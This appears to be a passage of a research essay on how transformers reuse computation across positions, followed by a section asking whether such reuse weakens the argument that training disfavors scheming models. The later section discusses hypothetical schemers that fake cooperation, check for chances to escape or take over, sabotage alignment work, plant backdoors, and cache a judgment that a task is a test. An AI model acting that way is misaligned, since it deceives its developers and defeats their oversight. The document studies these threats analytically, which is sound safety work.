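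Skipping a layer avoids the first problem, because it removes only what that layer would have added and leaves the rest of the state in place. Csordás and colleagues did this in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, using ten grade-school mathematics problems. They skipped a layer $s$ at every position up to a randomly chosen one, then measured how much the contribution of each higher layer $l$ changed at the positions after it. With $h$ for the normal states and $\bar h$ for the states after the intervention, the change is

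$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1} - \bar h_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}$$

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the network had large effects on later tokens, while skipping one in the second half had hardly any, except for a few layers at the very top. The upper layers still mattered for the prediction at their own position, so they seem to refine that prediction without producing much that later positions use. The measure was the largest effect over all positions and problems, so even occasional use should have shown up. But because they skipped only one layer at a time, they could have missed a result that two layers both supply.

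*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) repeats the test on models that process protein sequences. Again, skipping early layers usually changed later computations more than skipping late layers did.

If the pattern holds generally, the theoretical maximum overstates how much work is reused. In an 80-layer model, 79,001 cells can contribute to the top state at the end of a 1,000-token prompt. The skipping experiment suggests that nearly half of these cells, those in the upper layers of earlier columns, contribute little.

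A better count would combine the two interventions. If erasing a cell's state changes the answer but skipping the layer there doesn't, the cell is probably only carrying information. Disturbing several cells together would help find duplicated results. Csordás and colleagues ran both interventions, but they skipped layers over whole stretches of text rather than cell by cell and didn't turn the results into a count of total work.

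They did compute a "depth score", which averages the layer numbers in proportion to each layer's effect $e_l$ on later tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

In tests with 20 examples at each level, the score didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or the number of steps in factual questions. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the models don't use deeper computation for harder problems, but the models could still use more computation. If a harder problem made the model work at twice as many positions in the same layers, every $e_l$ might double and $d$ would stay the same.

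Erasure maps can detect greater depth in some models. In small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics, the maps showed that later steps of a calculation used higher layers, although the team examined only four examples.

### Replacing what earlier columns have stored

Another approach leaves the final column alone and changes what it can read. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, did this in four models with six or seven billion parameters, without retraining them. At a chosen layer $k$, they changed the states of all positions except the current one in several ways:

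- In the noise test, they replaced the states at layer $k$ with random vectors of the same length, or shuffled the numbers in each state. The layers above had to continue from these.
- In the freezing test, they copied each state from layer $k$ into all the layers above it, so that the earlier columns did no further work.
- In the swap test, they replaced the state of one word with that of another word from a different prompt.

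On questions about capital cities, the models answered as well as usual when the earlier tokens' columns were frozen from halfway up. They tolerated noise in those columns only in about the top 30% of layers. In the lower layers, either freezing or noise could reduce accuracy to chance.

The difference between freezing and noise was larger in Llemma-7B, a 32-layer model tested on adding and subtracting single-digit numbers. Freezing the earlier columns was harmless from about layer 16, so they had finished their useful processing by then. Noise was harmless only in the top tenth of the network, so the final column still needed to read the earlier ones until about layer 29.

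Freezing can therefore give an upper limit on the work an answer needs. Suppose 20 tokens come before the current one in a 32-layer model, and freezing them at layer 16 does no harm. The answer then needs at most $20 \times 16 + 32 = 352$ cells, compared with 652 if every cell that could contribute had to run. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz froze all earlier positions together, and finding the lowest harmless layer for each position separately would probably lower the limit further.

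When freezing lowers performance, the result is harder to interpret. An upper layer's matrices are trained on states from the layer just below, so a copy from much lower down may be in the wrong form even if it contains everything the final column needs. The results also vary between models. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 2 7B did as well as usual with its earlier columns frozen from layer 20, but Mistral-7B needed those columns to run through 30 of its 32 layers.

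The swap test keeps the states in a form the model can read. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the states for "Italy" with those for "France" in a question about Italy's capital, the models answered "Paris" if the swap came early enough. Swaps in the top third of the layers had no effect, and the models answered "Rome". This shows when the models had finished reading the country's column. It doesn't show whether that column held only the country's name or already held the capital too, because the swap replaces both at once. Matched swaps, like those between answers with equal and unequal confidence in the Gemma experiments, can distinguish some of these possibilities.

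### Earlier words without the work done on them

A more direct test would give the final column access to the earlier words but not to what the model had computed from them. If the model still gave the same answer, the final column could compute that answer from the words alone.

*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested several modifications on arithmetic problems such as 42 + 20 − 15, mainly in the 32-layer Llama-3-8B. One copied the original token vectors into a middle layer. Another ran each token through the lower layers with access only to itself and the marker that begins every text. With either of these, or with two similar methods, the modified model solved none of the problems that the full model could solve. The middle layers had probably never received states like these, so the failures aren't evidence that the model needs earlier intermediate results.

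The version that worked uses averages. For the token 42 in the first place, the researchers took its hidden state in many problems that began with 42 but contained other numbers, and averaged them. In symbols, the new state at position $t$ after $k$ layers is

$$\tilde h_{t,k} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,h_{t,k} \mid \text{the token at position } t \text{ is } x_t\,\right]$$

The average still reflects the number 42 and the general form of the problem, but nothing specific to the other numbers, so the column for the second number can't hold the sum of the first two.

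Mamidanna and colleagues applied this to the first 15 layers. In the next two layers, they let only the last token attend to the others. In the remaining 15, the last token could attend only to itself and the marker at the start. On sums of three numbers, this restricted model gave the right answer in 99.5% of the cases that the full model got right. The last column can therefore do all the adding without a partial sum from an earlier column.

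The result depended heavily on how the problem was written. The table shows the results for adding two numbers:

| Form of the problem | Accuracy of the full model | Share of those answers that the stripped-down model also got right |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols ("A + B =") | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 100% |
| Question and answer | 99.9% | 100% |
| Story about cookies | 99.8% | 0.5% |
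| Python program | 99.9% | 0.1% |

For the story and the program, earlier columns may have to determine what the numbers refer to before the last column can add them. But the method may also fail for technical reasons, such as cutting off communication too early, so, as with freezing, failure is less informative than success.

Success shows that the model can manage without partial sums, but the unmodified model may still compute them. The averages also retain whatever the first 15 layers compute from a number on its own, such as its size, so the last column receives more than the word itself. Sums of three small numbers may also be too easy for preparation to help. In the multiplication experiments, models with and without an incentive to prepare performed differently only on harder problems.

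Training a model under the restriction from the start would avoid the problem of unfamiliar states. Wu and colleagues built an attention mechanism that could do this. It uses a column's normal key and value for itself but substitutes others, $\tilde k_j$ and $\tilde v_j$, for every earlier position:

$$\text{output}_t = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_t}\, v_t + \sum_{j<t} e^{q_t \cdot \tilde k_j}\, \tilde v_j}{e^{q_t \cdot k_t} + \sum_{j<t} e^{q_t \cdot \tilde k_j}}$$

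They used it with states from a separate frozen model and with zeros. Zeros aren't perfectly neutral, because each earlier position still gets a share of the attention ($e^0 = 1$) and the column's own value shrinks as the text gets longer.

To provide the earlier tokens without the computation done on them, each layer would compute $\tilde k_j$ and $\tilde v_j$ from the original token vector at position $j$. Wu and colleagues didn't train this version, so their GPT-2 experiment lacks that comparison. Even with it, the difference in loss wouldn't measure how much computation is reused. A small difference could mean that earlier columns contribute little, or that they contribute a lot but the final column has enough spare capacity to recompute it.

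## Does reuse weaken the argument that training disfavors costly cognition?

Alignment researchers use the term "schemer" for a language model that has acquired a goal its developers didn't intend and cooperates during training only so that it can pursue that goal later. They call this behavior deceptive alignment. A schemer has to work out things that a model that simply cooperates can ignore, such as whether it is still in training and whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved. If training favors solutions that use less computation, it should favor the cooperative model.

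The argument is strongest if the schemer has to repeat its extra reasoning for every token or task. If it can store its conclusions and reuse them, that reasoning may take much less computation.

### The argument from speed

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a survey of early work on the subject, conjectures that among all programs that perform equally well on a set of tasks that don't require deception, the one that uses the least computation is not deceptive. A deceptive program would have to plan its deception as well as the task. The survey compares this to an employee who is given a job by the boss. An employee who thinks only about the job will do it, but one who also thinks about why the boss assigned it may start planning to take the boss's place, which doesn't help get the job done.

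For a program that runs one step at a time, "the least computation" can mean the lowest average or the lowest maximum number of steps across inputs. For a circuit, it can mean the least total work, measured by the number of gates, or the least serial depth, measured by the length of the longest path.

Whether training penalizes average or maximum computation affects whether it disfavors schemers. Suppose an honest model uses 2, 4 and 9 units of computation on three tasks, and a schemer uses 3 extra units to plot during each of the two easier ones. The schemer's maximum is still 9, so a training process that limits only the maximum wouldn't favor the honest model. But the schemer's average is 7, compared with 5 for the honest model. For this reason Paul Colognese, whose work the survey summarizes, favors penalizing the average. He counts any computation that doesn't help with the task as waste,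 whether the model is plotting or idling, so his argument requires only that the schemer use more computation on average, by any amount.

The survey also covers an anonymous author who compared an honest model with two kinds of schemer. The slow schemer stores little besides its own goal and has to work out what its trainers want again on each task. The fast schemer stores what its trainers want, along with a quick check for whether training is over. It needs hardly any more time than the honest model, but it has to store the check and a second goal. Storing a conclusion therefore reduces computation but uses more memory, so the case against schemers depends on how strongly training penalizes each.

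The conjecture could also fail for a reason unrelated to reuse. If the tasks vary enough, the fastest program may be one that searches for a procedure suited to each task. That search may select simple procedures, some of which may be deceptive. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger sketched a proof that if any task in a certain class can give rise to a deceptive model, one can construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

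### Three kinds of extra reasoning

Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), breaks the cost into parts:

- **Deciding to play along.** The model reasons from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training.
- **Checking for an opportunity.** The model judges, often and accurately enough, whether it could now escape or take over, and whether an apparent opportunity is a trap.
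- **Undermining its developers early.** The model might put backdoors in code or do deliberately poor work on alignment research, and it then has to avoid getting caught. A schemer can skip this part.

Carlsmith thinks the decision to play along may be easy. Checking for an opportunity seems harder to him, at least for models only somewhat more capable than humans. He compares it to deciding whether to attempt a coup in a surveillance state where the police keep setting traps and control much of what people hear. A schemer that checks too little may miss its chance or get caught, while one that checks too much will do worse at its tasks. Early undermining adds the most reasoning, because the model can no longer behave exactly like a cooperative one. Sabotaging the Manhattan Project would likewise have taken a spy more thought than pretending to be loyal, which only required acting like any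 other employee.

Carlsmith roughly estimates that the decision alone uses about $10/10{,}000$, or 0.1%, of the available computation. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. The decision takes at least ten steps, and the model can't start on its task until it has finished them.

Carlsmith compares this with a possible advantage of schemers, that their goals can be simpler than the one their developers intended. If representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a million of a network's trillion parameters, a simpler goal saves at most about 0.0001% of them. He finds it hard to believe that this saving would outweigh the 0.1% of computation, so his best guess is that the extra reasoning hurts schemers more than the simpler goal helps them. But he adds that training may not be sensitive to differences this small, and that choices such as when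 to stop training could easily matter more.

He also says it is unclear how the estimate applies to a model that can reason about its strategy in parallel with its task, or to one with a form of memory that lets it avoid repeating the decision on every pass.

### Storing the conclusion in the weights

Some researchers reply that a model would memorize the decision after reaching it a few times. The computation needed to reach it would then be negligible per token when averaged over all of training, which processes trillions of tokens for a large model.

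Skeptics object that ordinary training has no obvious way to preserve such a conclusion. The model's hidden states are discarded after each training text, and only the weights carry over to the next. Gradient descent changes the weights to lower the loss on the text just processed, not to copy the model's conclusions into them, so a conclusion can persist only if strengthening it would have improved the output.

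This condition is hard to meet in pretraining, because concluding that it should cooperate for now doesn't help a model predict the next word of a web page. The condition is easier to meet in reinforcement learning, where that conclusion can affect a long series of actions and the reward for them.

Suppose a model derives "do what the graders want" in layers 10 to 20, and later layers act on it. If reaching that conclusion sooner or more reliably would have improved the output, the gradient favors a more direct route to it, such as a feature in layer 3 that is active whenever the text looks like a task. Over many updates, this shortcut could replace the derivation. But if the derivation already works reliably and leaves enough layers for the task, there is little gradient pressure to replace it.

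Gradient descent can store a conclusion in the weights, and the pressure to do so is strongest when deriving the conclusion hurts performance. The speed-cost argument predicts that training will remove the hidden goal in these same cases. Which happens depends on which change is easier to reach from the current weights, and we can't determine that by counting computation.

The shortcut could also make the model stop being a schemer. Carlsmith points out that once a stored conclusion produces good behavior, training might keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. The model would then do well in training out of habit, and nothing in training would maintain the goal. To remain a schemer, a model has to keep some connection between its goal and its behavior, and that connection is part of what training should remove if the speed argument is right.

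A stored conclusion also takes up parameters, much as a goal does. If it needs about as many as Carlsmith allows for a concept, it uses 0.0001% of the network, which is also the most that a simpler goal would save. By these rough figures, storing the conclusion would remove the 0.1% of extra computation, and the parameters it uses would roughly cancel those saved by the simpler goal. The comparison would then favor neither kind of model.

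Defenders of the amortization reply add that a short rule about when to defect would take up a tiny part of what a network stores, so a penalty on stored information would remove much useful knowledge before it removed the rule. But such penalties don't have to remove everything equally. Weight decay, a common one, shrinks all the weights slightly at every update, and the loss counteracts this only for weights that improve the output. If the rule never affects the output in training, the only weights it uses that are kept from shrinking are those it shares with useful features.

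Some systems also have a memory outside the network that persists from one task to the next. A schemer could record its decision there without any change to its weights. Colognese notes that such memory weakens a speed prior. The survey adds that a heavy penalty on computation may have a very different effect if a model can spread its reasoning over many tasks. Carlsmith suggests that a conclusion kept in external memory resembles one stored in the parameters, so it should perhaps count as a storage cost too.

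### Storing a judgment for the rest of a text

A transformer can also reuse a result within a single text by reading the states of earlier positions. The skeptics' objection doesn't apply here, because the weights don't have to change while the model processes the text. However, this reuse saves computation only within that text.

A model fixing a program might find a few artificial-looking file names in the prompt and compute, in the column for one of them, that the task looks like a test. Later columns can read that judgment instead of examining the file names again. Gemma 3 27B reuses its assessment of its own answer in this way, but that doesn't show that models also reuse judgments about whether a task is a test.

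The schemer has to make the judgment again in each new conversation, because the stored states from the old one are no longer available. This adds little computation per token in a long conversation. If the judgment takes 0.1% of the computation at one position and the model makes it once in 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.0001% per token, plus whatever it takes to read the result. In a ten-token exchange, the average is 0.01%.

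New text can also make the judgment out of date. If the model opens a file and finds what look like real customer records, it may have to reconsider whether this is a test. It can't change the earlier column, so a new column has to combine the old judgment with the new evidence. Later columns then have to use the new judgment even though the old one is still stored. Updating a judgment may take less computation than making one from scratch, but someone who keeps setting traps can force frequent updates.

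How much computation the schemer saves therefore depends on the kind of reasoning. The decision to play along is the same in every conversation, so the weights could hold it permanently. Carlsmith similarly notes that a model could cache this decision more easily than the check for an opportunity. The weights could hold general rules for recognizing a test, and earlier columns could hold the current verdict, but the model still has to apply the rules to new evidence. Early undermining benefits least because each act of sabotage needs its own plan and excuse, though stored states can help the model keep its cover story consistent.

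A cooperative model may do some of this work too. Recognizing that a text looks like an exam helps predict what comes next, so a model with no hidden goal may compute the same feature, and the schemer could reuse it as a breadcrumb. The argument therefore applies only to the work that the cooperative model wouldn't do. That includes deciding what the feature means for the schemer's plans and, perhaps, checking for traps more carefully than the task requires.

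### Which costs could training act on?

A schemer can run short of time, serial depth or capacity, and storing a conclusion affects each of these differently:

| Resource | Conclusion stored in the weights | Conclusion stored in earlier columns |
|---|---|---|
| Running time per token | No saving in a fixed network | No saving in a fixed network |
| Serial depth | Can make the conclusion available in a lower layer | No saving within one pass |
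| Capacity | Frees what the derivation used, but takes up parameters | Frees later columns, but takes up room in the stored states |

Ordinary training can't reward a transformer for finishing sooner, because the network does the same arithmetic for a token in a given context whatever its goals. A fixed network will even prepare results that it rarely needs. Developers limit computation when they choose the network's size, but this limits the maximum and not the average. A schemer could use the spare computation at easy tokens, which made up most of the text in Du and colleagues' experiment.

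Developers could create time pressure deliberately. One proposal is to let a network produce its output at an intermediate layer and penalize it for using more layers. According to the survey, however, deception could still develop in the lower layers. Another option is to penalize long written reasoning. A schemer that reasons in writing would then benefit from writing its conclusion once and referring back to it, but a monitor might read that conclusion. Carlsmith also suggests putting models under time pressure and making them plan in text that people can read, although he warns that such measures could make the models less competitive.

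Carlsmith's estimate treats serial depth as the scarce resource because it assumes the model can't begin its task until it has made its decision. If the model can do both in parallel, the decision may not delay the task. Any delay affects the output only at tokens where the task needs nearly all the layers.

Reading the decision from an earlier column doesn't shorten the delay, because stored results never move to a lower layer. By Carlsmith's figures, a layer performs about ten steps, so his ten-step decision takes roughly one layer to compute. Reading a stored decision through attention also takes a layer, so it is no faster. The decision is available at a lower layer only if the weights contain a shortcut or the conclusion has been written out in the text.

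Some skeptics doubt that a model would learn to scheme within a single forward pass. Transformers can't multiply arbitrarily long numbers in one pass, even though training rewards correct arithmetic much more directly than it rewards scheming. A common answer is that deciding to play along may take only about half a dozen steps, which is simpler than multiplying two five-digit numbers. That would make scheming more plausible, but such a short chain also uses little of the network's depth, so the speed penalty for scheming would be smaller too.

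In a fixed network, limited capacity is the most plausible source of pressure against features that serve only a hidden goal. A hidden state has limited width, and a feedforward layer can compute only so many features at once, so these features may crowd out others that would improve the output. Carlsmith makes a related argument by comparing two people who stack bricks for a million years, one to earn money for his own project and the other because he loves stacking bricks. Carlsmith suspects that the second would be better at it, and that a model with all its machinery devoted to its task might have a similar advantage, though he gives this argument little weight.

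Storing a judgment in one column frees capacity in the columns that would otherwise compute it, but it also uses capacity in the state that holds the judgment and in the attention that retrieves it. In the GPT-2 experiments, preparing for later tokens raised the loss on the current prediction by only about 0.02 nats, so storing a few judgments may take very little capacity from everything else the model has to keep.

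A rough calculation gives an idea of how strong the pressure could be. In the experiments by Monea and colleagues, nearly tripling the number of parameters lowered the loss by 0.21 nats. If the loss falls by the same amount each time the model grows by the same factor, 0.1% more parameters would lower it by

$$0.21 \times \frac{\ln 1.001}{\ln (379/131)} \approx 0.0002 \text{ nats}$$

If losing 0.1% of a model's capacity does as much harm as losing 0.1% of its parameters, Carlsmith's decision would raise the loss by about 0.0002 nats per token. Reuse would make this increase smaller. The figure comes from small models trained on web text, and a schemer in reinforcement learning might lose more or less.

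A difference this small would be hard to detect between two finished models, but gradient descent makes many small changes during training, and the effects of a weak pressure can add up if its direction stays the same. This pressure can remove a hidden goal only if a series of small weight changes leads from the schemer to the cooperative model, with the loss falling throughout. If the first changes make the model worse at its task, the schemer could persist even though the cooperative model would need less computation.
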